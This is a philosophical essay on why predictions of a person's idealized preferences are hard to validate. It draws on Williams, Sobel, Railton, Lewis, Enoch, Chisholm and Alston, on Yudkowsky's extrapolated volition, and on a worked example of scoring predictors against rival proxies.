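# Circularity in validating predictions of idealized preferences

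## Idealized preferences and why predictions of them cannot be checked directly

An idealized preference is what a person would want, or would want for their actual self, under specified conditions better than their current ones, such as having fuller information, more time to think, or a calmer state of mind. Philosophers use the notion to explain what is good for someone and what someone has reason to do. Doctors and relatives rely on a version of it when they decide for a patient who cannot, and some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very capable AI system should act on it. Somebody has to predict the preference because the person is not in the better conditions and may never be. Most idealized preferences are never observed, so anyone assessing the predictions has to compare them with something other than the preference itself.

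### A plain mistake and a harder case

Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams holds that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. One can argue that he does, because his wish for gin and his belief about the bottle would explain his drinking in the way reasons usually explain actions. But on Williams's account, a desire gives a person no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to believe that the act would satisfy it. The man fits either description, since his desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on his false belief that it is gin. His more general desire for gin does not depend on that belief, but petrol will not satisfy it.

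This case requires little theory. Telling the man what is in the bottle corrects him by his own standards, without taking a position on what he ought to care about. A bystander who predicts that he would refuse the drink if he knew what it was can check the prediction by telling him and watching what he does.

Some predictions of idealized preferences are much harder to check than others. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a person with no desire for pineapple who would love it on tasting it, and a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. The first person can check the prediction by tasting pineapple, but the woman can check hers directly only by getting married.

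In these cases it is still fairly clear that the person should decide in the state in which they know what they are getting. It is less clear in an invented case where a widower keeps his late wife's piano. Three months after her death, he cannot bear to part with it. In three years, if his grief eases, he would sell it without much regret and be glad of the space. His lease is ending, he is travelling and out of reach, and his daughter has to decide this week whether to pay for storage or sell. She knows him well and may be able to predict both answers, but she still has to choose which to go by. The later man is calmer and has had longer to think. But the grieving man need not be wrong about anything in the way the drinker was wrong about the petrol. He knows what a piano is and what it would fetch, and he may know that grief fades. One could even argue that he sees best what the piano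 meant.

### The vocabulary

*Qualifying conditions* are the circumstances under which a person's verdict counts, including their information, time and emotional state. A *theory of idealization* is a claim about which conditions make the verdict authoritative, and why. One such theory is that we should go by the calm man's verdict because grief distorts judgement. A rival theory is that we should go by the grieving man's verdict because he still feels what is at stake.

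The daughter is a *predictor*, which is anything that produces an answer about what someone's idealized preference is. A statistical model or an AI system can also be one. The *ground truth* is the set of correct answers against which one would ideally score her predictions, in this case whatever her father would want under the right qualifying conditions. Nobody has a record of that, so anyone who wants to score her must use a *proxy*, an observable verdict that stands in for the idealized preference. The proxy might be what her father said before he left, what he says when he gets home, or what other widowers in his position said after three years.

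### Five accounts of the conditions

Sobel traces much of the modern work to a test from John Stuart Mill. Under this test, if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for the person's well-being. Later philosophers have disagreed about what should replace "fully acquainted" and whose response should count.

Roderick Firth's paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) contains what the philosopher Jason Kawall calls perhaps the best-known explicit defence of an ideal observer theory. For Firth, an ethical statement is a statement about how any ideal observer would react to the thing in question. Such an observer knows every non-ethical fact, can picture them all vividly, has no personal stake, and is dispassionate and consistent. Firth was analysing moral judgements, and his observer is no particular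 person, so the observer's reaction is not yet the widower's preference. But a theorist who applied the dispassion requirement to personal choices would exclude the grieving widower from the start.

Peter Railton (1986) defines someone's good as what he would want himself to want or pursue if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in thinking or in fitting means to ends. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, restates this with two versions of one individual: if the idealized A, fully rational and fully informed, wants the non-idealized A to desire X, then X is good for A. The theory needs both versions because a man who knew everything would have no use for a guidebook, but he might well want his ignorant counterpart to buy one. The idealized self is therefore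 an adviser rather than a model to copy. The widower's adviser would know exactly how the grief was going to go, but Railton's conditions don't require him to be calm, and it does not follow that he would want the widower to sell.

Williams starts from a person's "subjective motivational set", which includes desires, loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction. On his account, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from that set could lead them to do it. Such deliberation removes false beliefs. It can also work out how to fit several aims together, settle which of two conflicting aims matters more, or help the person imagine what an outcome would be like, which may create or remove a desire. It cannot produce a motive that has no basis in what the person already cares about. Williams takes an example from a Henry James story, in which Owen Wingrave's family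 of soldiers insists that he join the army, though he hates everything about military life. If no sound deliberation from his own concerns would lead Owen to enlist, his relatives are wrong to say that he has a reason to, however strongly they feel about it.

Williams acknowledges that the limits of such deliberation are vague, writing that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He regards this vagueness as a merit in a theory of practical reasoning, but it makes predictions harder to score. If sound deliberation could lead the widower either to keep the piano or to sell it, there is no single correct answer for his daughter to predict.

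David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposes a schema on which something is a value exactly when people like us would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He asks, among other things, which conditions are ideal and who counts as one of us. His own condition is full imaginative acquaintance. As Sobel explains it, the person must be able to imagine the option with complete accuracy but need not know every true proposition, presumably because many truths add nothing to a sense of what it would be like to live with the option. The widower would have to picture both the corner of the room empty and the piano standing there unplayed for years.

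The idea entered AI as "extrapolated volition". Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, introduces it with a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade, and you bring it because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what you know. This is the easy case, because your friend only lacks information. Yudkowsky extrapolates what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and had greater self-knowledge and somewhat more self-control. Someone who wants revenge on another family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, believing he does it out of pure goodness, might stop if he could see how much of his motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

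The proposal for AI applies this to everybody. A superintelligent system would do what existing people would want it to do if they were extrapolated in this way, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. Yudkowsky intends it for a very advanced system whose builders already know how to give it complicated goals, and advises against it as a first project. He proposes it partly because he distrusts present opinion. He suggests that if the ancient Greeks had written their own values into such a machine, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. He also concedes that even "know more" seems value-laden, and that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others, a question the widower's daughter already faces.

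### Detecting a good and making one

Suppose a philosopher says that selling the piano is good for the widower and that the widower would, under the right conditions, favour selling it. There are two ways to understand the connection between these claims.

On the *tracking view*, the good exists independently and the right conditions help a person detect it. Similarly, a defendant either committed the crime or didn't before the trial began, and rules of evidence are useful to the extent that they help the jury reach a verdict that matches what happened. On the *constitutive view*, the idealized response makes the thing good for the person, and there is no independent fact for the response to detect. This is more like a mayoral election, where the count makes someone the winner and there is no earlier fact about who won. Sobel defines subjective accounts of well-being this way, as accounts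 on which the relevant desire grounds the truth about what is good for someone rather than merely tracking it. Two philosophers could agree about what is good for a person in every case and still disagree about whether the idealized response explains the good or the good explains the response.

On the tracking view, a prediction can go wrong in two ways. The daughter may misjudge what her father would say when calm, or she may predict his answer correctly but he may be wrong, even when calm, about what is good for him. On the constitutive view, if the conditions are right and she correctly predicts his answer under them, she cannot be wrong about what is good for him.

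But a constitutive theory then depends heavily on which conditions count as "right". Rules of evidence can be judged by whether they help juries find out what happened, and a later confession can show that they led a jury astray. Voting rules can't be judged this way, because there is no prior fact about who the mayor is, so people defend them on other grounds, such as fairness. It is less obvious what grounds could support a constitutive theory's choice of conditions, and David Enoch has argued that most such theories have none.

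The two views are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky hopefully compares agreement on extrapolated volition with agreement on the experimental method. Two scientists may disagree about the mass of the electron and still agree on how to measure it. But the electron's mass doesn't depend on what anyone measures, whereas Yudkowsky's own theory of ethics identifies what is right, for a given speaker, with that speaker's extrapolated volition, so there is no further quantity for the extrapolation to measure. The comparison may show why people who disagree could settle on a common procedure, but it gives them much less reason to trust the result.

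### What he would say, and whether it should count

What the widower would say under specified conditions, such as being fully informed about his finances and three years past the death, is a psychological question. It is difficult because his answer cannot be observed directly. Engineers cannot test whether a demolished bridge would have carried a heavier train, but they can estimate it from the drawings, the surviving steel and the record of similar bridges. The daughter can likewise estimate her father's answer from his past decisions and what happened to other people, and more evidence of this kind should improve her estimate.

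The more ideal the conditions, the harder it is to know what someone would prefer under them. Sobel, who defends informed-desire accounts, reports the common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealized agent would want. He has also questioned whether one person could have all the information at once. To compare every first kiss they might have had, a person would need to know what each would be like as a first kiss, and someone who has experienced many can no longer find that out. If that is right, no possible person satisfies some of the conditions in the literature, and there may be no answer to what such a person would say. More modest conditions avoid this problem. There is presumably a fact about what the widower would say in three years, although it won't be available by Friday, when his daughter needs it.

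Whether those conditions are the right ones is a question of authority, and evidence cannot settle it in the same way. Suppose the daughter had a machine that could compute without error what her father would say in any state she described. It shows that he would say to keep the piano if he were grieving and had all the financial facts, and to sell it if he were calm three years later. She now knows what he would say in both states, but not which answer to act on. Running the machine again would add his verdicts in other states, but it would not establish which state has authority over the decision unless she already had some view about what gives a state authority.

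The same gap exists when someone scores a predictor. Suppose researchers ask a hundred widowers about a treasured possession at three months and again at three years, and a statistical model correctly predicts ninety of the later answers and forty of the earlier ones. The score of ninety is good evidence that the model predicts what widowers say after three years. It measures accuracy about idealized preferences only if the three-year state is the one that counts, and a critic who gives authority to the earlier state would report the same model's score as forty. Researchers who build predictors for unconscious patients must make a similar choice. The choice is easy to overlook in the gin drinker's case, because all five accounts favour a verdict informed by what is really in the bottle.

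## The circularity charge, step by step

The circularity charge starts from the choice that faced the researchers with the hundred widowers. A test of whether a predictor is right about idealized preferences appears to assume the theory of idealization that people disagree about. The argument runs as follows:

1. According to a theory of idealization T, a person's verdict has authority if they give it under qualifying conditions C.
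2. Nobody has given a verdict under C, so researchers score the predictor against proxy verdicts from some other conditions D.
3. A high score shows that the predictor agrees with verdicts under D.
4. The score supports a claim about verdicts under C only with the help of a *bridge premise*, which is that verdicts under D match verdicts under C.
5. Researchers can defend the bridge premise by relying on T itself, on a rival theory, or on independent knowledge of what is good for the person.
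6. If they rely on T, they assume the theory in question. If they rely on a rival, someone can ask the same question about the rival. If they had the independent knowledge, they could score the predictor against that and would not need the proxy.
7. Therefore a high score gives no reason to believe that a predictor is right about idealized preferences, except to someone who already accepts a theory of idealization.

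In the widower's case, T might be the theory that calm and full information give a verdict its authority. C would then be complete calm and knowledge of every relevant fact. D might be a questionnaire he fills in three years after his wife's death, when he is mostly calm but has a poor idea of what storage costs. Steps 1 to 4 are hard to dispute. The inference in step 6 is too quick, and the conclusion holds for only some of the things people want from a score.

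### How far a proxy can be off

The bridge premise can be partly true, and an example shows how much the degree matters. Suppose the questions are yes/no, the predictor matches the proxy on 90 out of 100, and the proxy matches the verdicts under C on 80. The predictor is then right about C on between 70 and 90 questions, depending on how many of its misses fall on questions where the proxy is itself wrong. If the proxy matches C on only 60, the range falls to between 50 and 70. A predictor that matched that proxy perfectly would be right about C on exactly 60, so improving a predictor from 90 to 100 on the proxy may make it worse at predicting the verdicts under C.

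In many fields, a researcher can check how well a proxy predicts its target by comparing the two. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) asks whether a benchmark translated into a language can replace one written in that language. Both benchmarks exist, so one can run the same AI models on each and see whether the conclusions agree. The paper also cites Alaa and colleagues (2025), who found that high scores on medical exam benchmarks do not predict performance on real clinical records. Without those records, many people might have assumed that they did. Nobody can make the same comparison for verdicts under C, because nobody has a record of them.

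That leaves the three kinds of support in step 5. Researchers need T, or something like it, to decide which differences between D and C matter, because there are always countless differences, including the weather and the colour of the questionnaire. Once they have used T to pick out information, they can do ordinary psychology. They might give people more and more facts about storage costs and resale prices, and find that answers stop changing after the fifth fact. That would be decent, non-circular evidence that the remaining facts wouldn't change the answers either. But the researchers chose to study the effect of information because of T. Someone who gives authority to fresh grief would want to know how people answer closer to the death rather than as they grow calmer.

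Relying on a rival theory helps when both theories support the same proxy. A theorist who thinks calm is irrelevant may still agree that an answer doesn't count if the person misheard the price. Supporters of both theories can then exclude the same answers. When the theories support different proxies, switching between them only changes which theory the researchers have assumed.

Independent knowledge is a more promising source than step 6 allows. People could tell water from gin before anyone knew the chemistry of either. Similarly, even on the constitutive view, someone may know that a thing is good for a person without knowing which theory explains why. But such knowledge is plentiful in cases like the man with the glass of petrol, where few people need a predictor, and scarce in cases like the widower's.

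### Three uses of a score

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's (2013) account of validity to machine-learning benchmarks. Under this account, researchers should state what they intend to infer from a score and the conditions under which the inference would hold, then give evidence for and against those conditions. More general inferences need stronger conditions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) similarly recommends judging people's reports of what they value in AI responses by how the reports will be used, such as to explain how people perceive a response or to predict which one they will pick next. Someone who asks whether the widower model's ninety is a valid score should therefore first say what they want to conclude from it.

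They may want to conclude only that the model is accurate about D. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), for example, AI agents predicted what experimental subjects would choose, and the researchers counted how often the predictions matched the subjects' own choices. An agent that knew nothing about the subject matched 65% of the time. Agents that had seen a subject's earlier choices did better on average than agents that had the subject's stated preferences, and as few as two observed choices could be as useful as the statement. If the claim is about what the subjects chose, their choices are the ground truth, so the researchers need no bridge premise and their validation is not circular.

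A reader might go further and take the same match rate to show what the subjects would choose after a week's thought and a course in probability. This is a claim about C, so it needs the bridge premise. It still isn't circular as long as the reader treats it as a psychological claim and doesn't infer that those choices have authority, so even someone who thinks reflection is overrated could accept it.

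The charge is strongest when someone uses the score to show that T is the right theory. Suppose T's supporters choose the three-year answers because T favours calm, train a model on such answers, and cite its score of ninety as evidence for T. This is viciously circular, because they used T to decide which answers count as correct. Supporters of the grief theory could train a model on the three-month answers instead, and perhaps it would score ninety too. Each result would show that people's answers in the chosen state are predictable, which has little to do with whether that state has authority.

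A high score like this gives T a little support. T requires that there be a verdict, and there might be none if people's three-year answers changed unpredictably from one day to the next. A high score rules that out. But the grief theory gets the same support from its own high score, so nobody has a reason to prefer either theory.

The circularity also depends on how the researchers chose the proxy. If they had chosen it on grounds that both camps accept, such as correcting plain mistakes about prices, T could have done worse than its rival on the test, and doing better would have been some evidence for T.

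### Two predictors that more data cannot rank

Suppose researchers ask each person in a new group of a hundred bereaved people one yes/no question, whether to sell a particular possession, at three months and again at three years. Each set of answers is a proxy, and the two sets agree on 70 of the hundred questions. Two predictors, F and G, each match 65 of those 70 answers. On the other 30 questions, F matches the three-year answer 25 times and G matches it 5 times.

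| | Matches on the 70 agreed questions | Sides with three-year answer (of 30) | Sides with three-month answer (of 30) | Score on three-year proxy | Score on three-month proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 65 | 25 | 5 | 90 | 70 |
| G | 65 | 5 | 25 | 70 | 90 |

A predictor's answer to a disputed yes/no question matches exactly one of the two proxies. So if it gets *a* of the agreed questions right and there are *d* disputed ones, its two scores add up to 2*a* + *d*. For both F and G, that is 130 + 30, or 160. If two predictors do equally well on the agreed questions, the one that scores higher on one proxy must score lower on the other by the same amount.

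More questions would make the scores more precise but would not help the researchers decide which predictor to use. With a hundred questions, the standard error on a score of 90 is about three percentage points, and with ten thousand it is about 0.3. If the proportions held, the researchers would become very confident that F matches 90% of three-year answers, and equally confident that G matches 90% of three-month answers.

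The ideal verdicts need not match either proxy on every question. Suppose they match both proxies on the 70 agreed questions and match each proxy on 15 of the disputed ones. F and G would then each be right on between 75 and 85 questions. Which of them was ahead would depend on which 15 disputed questions matched which proxy, and that can't be determined from either set of scores.

A different kind of evidence could help. Suppose the researchers discover that on 12 of the disputed questions, the three-month answer depended on a wrong figure for the cost of storage, and that with the right figure the person would have given the three-year answer at three months. Both camps should accept the correction, so the proxies now agree on 82 questions. If F had matched the three-year answer on 10 of those 12 and G on 2, F now matches 75 of the agreed questions and G matches 67. F's scores become 90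 on the three-year proxy and 78 on the three-month proxy, and G's become 70 and 82. F now leads on the agreed questions, which is a real finding about the two predictors. But G still scores higher on the three-month proxy because of the 18 remaining disputes, which no fact about storage will settle.

### Chisholm's wheel

Philosophers have known of a more general version of this circle since antiquity. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, takes his version from Montaigne. To tell true appearances from false ones, we need a procedure. But to know that the procedure is good, we have to know that it sorts appearances correctly, which requires already knowing which ones are true. Chisholm compares this with sorting apples. We can throw out the bad apples because we already know how they look and taste, but we are still trying to find out how to recognize bad beliefs.

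Chisholm separates two questions, what we know and how we are to decide whether we know it. The sceptic says that answering either one requires first answering the other, so we can answer neither. Those Chisholm calls "methodists" start with a criterion and use it to judge particular beliefs, while "particularists" start with things they are sure of and work out criteria from those. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* cites a moral version from Michael DePaul, who asks which of our actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. For idealized preferences, the questions would be which verdicts have authority and which conditions give it to them.

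A methodist here would choose full information and calm as the conditions and accept whatever people say under them. Chisholm objects that methodists' criterion is "very broad and far-reaching and at the same time completely arbitrary". He also thinks that Hume's empiricism, the best-known example, rejects good beliefs along with bad ones, since it leaves us unable to know that there are trees or houses. A methodist about calm might likewise have to discard every verdict given in love or in grief.

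Chisholm prefers particularism, though he admits that all three positions beg the question against the others. A particularist about idealization would start with the gin drinker, be certain that his verdict counts for more once he knows what is in the bottle, and infer that true belief is one of the qualifying conditions. The sceptic can reply, as at the end of step 6, that if you can already see which apples are good, you don't need a method for sorting them. But someone who can recognize a plainly rotten apple may still want help with a doubtful one. Chisholm goes from clear cases to general rules, such as trusting the senses unless something about the occasion gives a reason not to. Researchers could likewise check a proxy on cases where they are sure what is good for the person, then rely on it where they aren't.

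This is a good reply to step 6, and people calibrate many instruments this way, but it doesn't extend to the disputed questions. Any sensible proxy tends to give the same answer in cases where everyone is sure. The three-month and three-year proxies could both pass every such check and still give different answers about 30 possessions.

### Alston's circular arguments

William Alston was more optimistic than the sceptic about some circular arguments. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), he considers how one might show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to compile a track record by checking a large sample of perceptual beliefs and finding, say, that 97% were true. But to check whether there really was a goldfinch outside the window, somebody has to look, or look at a photograph, or read an instrument. Anyone who accepts the premises is therefore already trusting perception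 in practice, which Alston calls *epistemic circularity*. This differs from the circularity of "p, therefore p" because the conclusion that perception is reliable is not among the premises.

He argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If a person can have justified beliefs about goldfinches just by seeing them, without first having to justify the claim that seeing is reliable, then the premises are justified and can support the conclusion. But the argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, since they would doubt the premises too. And a person who insists on justifying every premise by a further argument will eventually need the conclusion as a premise, which makes the reasoning logically circular.

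The same defence would give T only a conditional conclusion. If the three-year verdict has authority, then a score of ninety against three-year answers is evidence of accuracy about idealized preferences, even if nobody can prove it to a critic. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts, Alston himself wrote in 1993 that one could say as much for gazing into a crystal ball. If the ball is reliable, its track record, checked by further gazing, will show that it is. People who ask which sources to trust want to separate the good from the bad, and he described this kind of answer as "a stone instead of bread". *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that he was right to be uneasy, and that accepting circular arguments has greater drawbacks than he thought.

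The same encyclopedia article describes an example from Jonathan Vogel that comes closer to what researchers do. Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but has never checked its reliability. Each time she looks at it, she notes the reading and concludes that the tank holds that much fuel. After doing this many times, she concludes from her notes that the gauge has always been right. Someone who uses T to pick the correct answers, and then reports that T picks correct answers, reasons in much the same way, except that Roxanne could check her gauge independently by putting a dipstick in the tank.

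Some checks of a source against itself are less empty than Roxanne's. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends judging a witness's reliability from the witness's own testimony, if the testimony is rich and the listener is critical. Presumably this works because a long story gives a liar many chances to contradict himself. Researchers could likewise look for contradictions in the three-year answers, such as a person saying they would sell the piano to buy something else, then sell that to buy the piano back. A proxy with many such contradictions would be poor on any theory. But grieving people can be as consistent as calm ones, so both proxies might pass this test.

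Using T to check T is harder to defend than using perception to check perception. T's defenders might say that everyone is in the same position, since nobody can check perception without perceiving, and we don't give up on perception. But we can't learn about goldfinches without using our senses at all, and nobody can seriously stop using them. There are several theories of idealization, and a person can easily switch from one to another. Someone who completely trusts their eyes, memory and arithmetic can still have no idea whether F is better than G.

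### Can ordinary standards of evidence help?

In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Jason Kawall (2006) defends these theories against an objection that sounds close to the circularity charge. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, setting out what he takes to be Hume's worries, says that we "cannot begin to anticipate" how an observer who knew everything would react. Kawall answers that we only need to predict the observer's reactions, and that we can do this without taking up the observer's standpoint, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. We also don't need to be certain, or to know that we know, since most epistemologists have given up both demands. Being reliably correct is enough, and Kawall thinks that in ordinary cases we are. As we learn the facts and allow for our biases, he says, our judgements "will come to mirror" those of ideal observers.

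That last claim is, in effect, a bridge premise, and Kawall gives some support for it. Torture horrifies us, and nobody has explained why more information would make an ideal observer feel differently. The burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the observer's view of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though such a dependence is possible. Kawall also suggests looking at people of exceptional character, such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. She was well informed about the lives of the poor and took their suffering seriously, so we have good reason to expect a virtuous ideal observer to approve of work like hers. He concedes that we won't be able to predict the observer's view in some cases, for instance when it depends on the hidden motives of a very good liar.

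These standards are reasonable, and they help anyone who claims accuracy for C, because they stop a critic from rejecting every bridge premise just because nobody has proved it. Under them, the daughter can say that her father will probably be calmer in three years, that she has seen him get over other losses, and that her guess about his answer is a fair one. If someone has fixed C as calm and full information, such evidence can even favour F over G.

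The bat example is of limited help, though. A zoologist who predicts what a bat will do can release it and watch, and people trust the method because of a history of such tests. Kawall can reply that a method may be reliable even if no one has tested it. He is right on the theories of knowledge he relies on, so on those theories people may well know what an ideal observer would say. But researchers score a predictor because they don't yet know whether it is reliable, and the possibility that it is doesn't make agreement with D a test of agreement with C.

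We don't need Kawall's argument to check accuracy about D alone, because the answers are available. The argument also doesn't help show that T is the right theory. Kawall takes an ideal observer theory as given and asks whether we could know what the observer would think, whereas David Enoch asks why idealized responses should matter at all. Picking Dorothy Day as an exemplar also requires some prior idea of good character, and Kawall acknowledges that a theory of virtuous observers would need a separate account of the virtues. Someone who admires composure will choose different exemplars from someone who admires devotion to the dead, and the two sets may well disagree about the piano.

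Kawall says that people can disagree about how to apply any plausible moral theory, and attributes this to human fallibility. Fallibility explains the five agreed questions that F and G each get wrong. It doesn't explain the other 30, because a flawless predictor of the three-year answers would disagree with a flawless predictor of the three-month answers on every one of them.

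## Enoch's question "why idealize?" and Sobel's answer

The remaining disputes between the three-month and three-year answers would end if someone could show why one state deserves more authority than the other. On the tracking view, the better state is the one in which people more reliably detect what is good for them. In *Why idealize?* (*Ethics*, 2005), David Enoch argues that supporters of the constitutive view cannot give this reason and that most of them have no other. Sobel replied in the same journal with a reason he thinks they can give, though it supports some qualifying conditions much better than others.

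### The watch

Looking at a watch is a sensible way to find out the time, and it works better if the watch has fresh batteries and a clean mechanism. The watch needn't be perfect as long as it is close enough. We can easily explain why the batteries matter, since the time doesn't depend on the watch and a watch with flat batteries will probably show the wrong time. Judgements of height, another of Enoch's examples, work the same way. We put more trust in a judgement about who is taller if the judge saw both people side by side in good light, because their heights don't depend on anyone's judgement.

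Enoch says the natural answer to "why idealize?" is that some conditions are better than others because they help us track a fact that doesn't depend on our response. But if the reading on your watch determined what time it was, any reading would be correct. You would then have no reason to change the batteries, or at least not to make the watch more accurate.

On the constitutive view, the widower's response is like the reading on that second watch. If his wanting to sell the piano makes selling good for him, there is no prior fact about what is good for him that being calm could help him detect. If a theorist says he sees more clearly when he is calm, she has gone back to the tracking view, unless she can name something else that he sees.

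Enoch also argues that a constitutive theorist has a positive reason to leave people's responses as they are. Railton wants a person's good to suit and engage that person, and Williams wants a person's reasons to be able to explain what they do. Both aims concern the actual person, who may have little in common with a fully informed adviser. Enoch thinks these theorists start from actual desires, notice that these would give someone who mistakes petrol for gin a reason to drink it with tonic, and then add ideal conditions to avoid such results. If actual desires had given acceptable results, he thinks, none of them would have idealized.

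Hardly anyone thinks that only actual desires matter, because of cases like the gin drinker's. If only actual desires mattered, researchers could validate a predictor simply by asking people what they want today.

### Getting the right results

An idealizer might answer that the conditions are justified because they give the right results. They imply that the man should not drink the petrol and that the woman should not marry her sweetheart. Philosophers call a theory extensionally adequate if it gives the right verdict in every case, and Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealizing theories do.

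He still thinks they need something more, because many theories could match the same verdicts. Someone could list everything that is good for each person in each situation and propose that things are good because they are on the list. If the list were accurate, the theory would never give a wrong verdict, but nobody would believe its explanation. We need some reason to think that being wanted under ideal conditions makes a thing good, and a perfect match doesn't supply one.

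Researchers can make the same mistake with a proxy. Suppose they read both sets of answers, find that the three-year ones seem wiser, and adopt those as correct. A predictor's score would then partly measure its agreement with the researchers' own opinions about what bereaved people should do with their furniture. Those opinions may be good, but researchers who use them to choose the correct answers are relying on a view of what is good for people that doesn't come from the three-year answers.

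Sobel doubts that philosophers idealize to get results they have already decided on. That would be a strange method, he argues, because it is so hard to know what a highly idealized person would want. This argument is only partly convincing, because a theorist can choose conditions to fit a few easy cases, such as petrol and tonic, without knowing what the same conditions imply about pianos.

### The prophet

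David Lewis offered a different defence, based on what people already do. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it fully, and we trust our reaction more once we have. Perhaps the theory of idealization just makes this practice explicit.

Enoch answers with an invented theory, the Ideal Prophet Theory, which holds that an action is religiously required exactly when a prophet in ideal conditions senses that it is. The theory's proponent doesn't believe in God, and describes both the sensing and the conditions in terms an atheist could accept. Asked why the conditions matter, he points out that believers trust prophets more in those conditions. But believers do so because they think the conditions help a prophet find out what God requires. The proponent rejects that belief, so the believers' practice gives him no reason to care about the conditions. Enoch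 thinks Lewis's defence fails in the same way. We value full imagination because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that it helps us detect values that exist independently of our responses.

The comparison works only if ordinary talk about reasons depends on independent values the way the religion depends on God. Marko Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, denies this and cites surveys in which people don't clearly treat moral and other normative questions as having objective answers. He reports objections from Attila Tanyi, who says such surveys collect unconsidered reactions, and Yifan Sun, who thinks the results are neutral between the two views. Jurjako replies that newer surveys ask people to reflect first. Neutral results would be enough for him anyway, because he only needs to show that talk about reasons can make sense without independent values.

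Enoch anticipated evidence of this kind. He says that the commitments built into the practice are what matter, and that participants may describe them wrongly. That is possible, but then he needs other evidence of what the commitments are. The fact that people correct their first reactions isn't enough, because they do that with jokes too. Someone who laughed at a remark they had misheard may agree that it wasn't really funny, but few of us would conclude from this that remarks are funny whether or not they could amuse anyone. Jurjako thinks idealization makes sense wherever people distinguish how things seem from how they are. This seems right, and it weakens Enoch's case against Lewis.

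Enoch makes an exception for theorists who want to revise the practice. Such a theorist can admit that ordinary talk presupposes independent values, argue that there are none, and recommend the constitutive theory as the best replacement. Similarly, someone who stops believing in God can no longer say that God commands a day of rest, but may still have a good reason of their own to keep one. As Sobel points out, Lewis, Railton, Williams and Richard Brandt all offered their theories in roughly this spirit, so Enoch's exception covers many of the people he seemed to be criticizing.

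It helps them less with any particular condition, because a revisionist has to decide which parts of the old practice to keep. If people have trusted the judgments they make when calm because they thought calm reveals independent values, the revisionist needs a new reason to go on trusting those judgments.

### A second complaint

In a footnote, Enoch separates his question from an earlier complaint by Mark Johnston, Arthur Ripstein and Hallvard Lillehammer. Enoch asks why a constitutive theorist should idealize at all. The other three say that even if there is a reason to idealize in some way, any preference for one idealization over another is arbitrary. Sobel quotes Ripstein, who says there is "no way to choose between them" without considering the results, and that doing so requires an independent standard of practical reason.

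This is close to the circularity charge, but an answer to Enoch's question might not help the researchers with two sets of answers. They already agree that a widower's first reaction on a bad day may not count, but disagree about whether to use his answer at three months or at three years. One respectable answer to "why idealize?" is that people can be mistaken about their reasons, and supporters of both proxies can accept that.

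Enoch's argument limits how the researchers can defend their choice. If they hold the constitutive view, they can't justify using the three-year answers by saying that calm people are more often right about what is good for them. They can say that these answers are closer to what people would say under the researchers' qualifying conditions, but then they need some other reason for those conditions. If they hold the tracking view, they can say that calm people are more often right, but they need evidence of what is good for widowers beyond what calm widowers say. Researchers who claim only to predict three-year answers need neither that reason nor that evidence.

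Sobel rejects Ripstein's claim as well. He doesn't think that considering a theory's results always involves an independent standard, although he says he lacks the space to argue the point and won't rely on it. Instead he tries to show that we can choose between idealizations without considering their results.

### Tasting ice cream

His example is a careful test of which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. The testers might have her clear her palate between flavours, make sure she is about equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do this double-blind, so that nobody steers the test towards a particular winner. They have good reasons to prefer this procedure to a sloppier one, and none of those reasons depends on a view about which flavour she likes or ought to like.

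Like Enoch's watch, the test tracks something independent of her response, in this case what each flavour is like for her to eat. Sobel thinks that ideal conditions do the same for larger choices, by giving a person an accurate view of what it would be like to live with each option. He thinks that what an option would be like isn't yet a fact about what is good, and that the person's desires, formed with that accurate view, settle what is good for them. Sobel takes the standard from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who asked what someone would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it.

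One might still ask why a constitutive theorist should care about the forecast, if desires make things good. Sobel answers that a desire based on a bad forecast isn't fully a desire for its object. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart does want to marry him in the ordinary sense. But she wants the happy marriage to a compatible man that she has imagined, and her desire would disappear if she saw what the real marriage would be like. Informed desires, in Sobel's phrase, are "more genuinely for their object". He thinks this is what people mean when they say afterwards that they never really wanted something. If desires for a thing make it good, giving authority to the desires that are most truly for that thing is hardly ad hoc.

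He mentions another possible reason, in the spirit of Hume. We use reason to find out what is true, and desires can't be true or false, so reason has influenced a person's desires as far as it can if they form those desires with all the facts. Sobel sets this aside because it would require every fact, which neither Williams nor Lewis asked for. Lillehammer also objects that this defence uses a normative notion, rationality, to explain normative facts. The forecast seems a better reason, since it explains why some facts matter and the rest can be left out.

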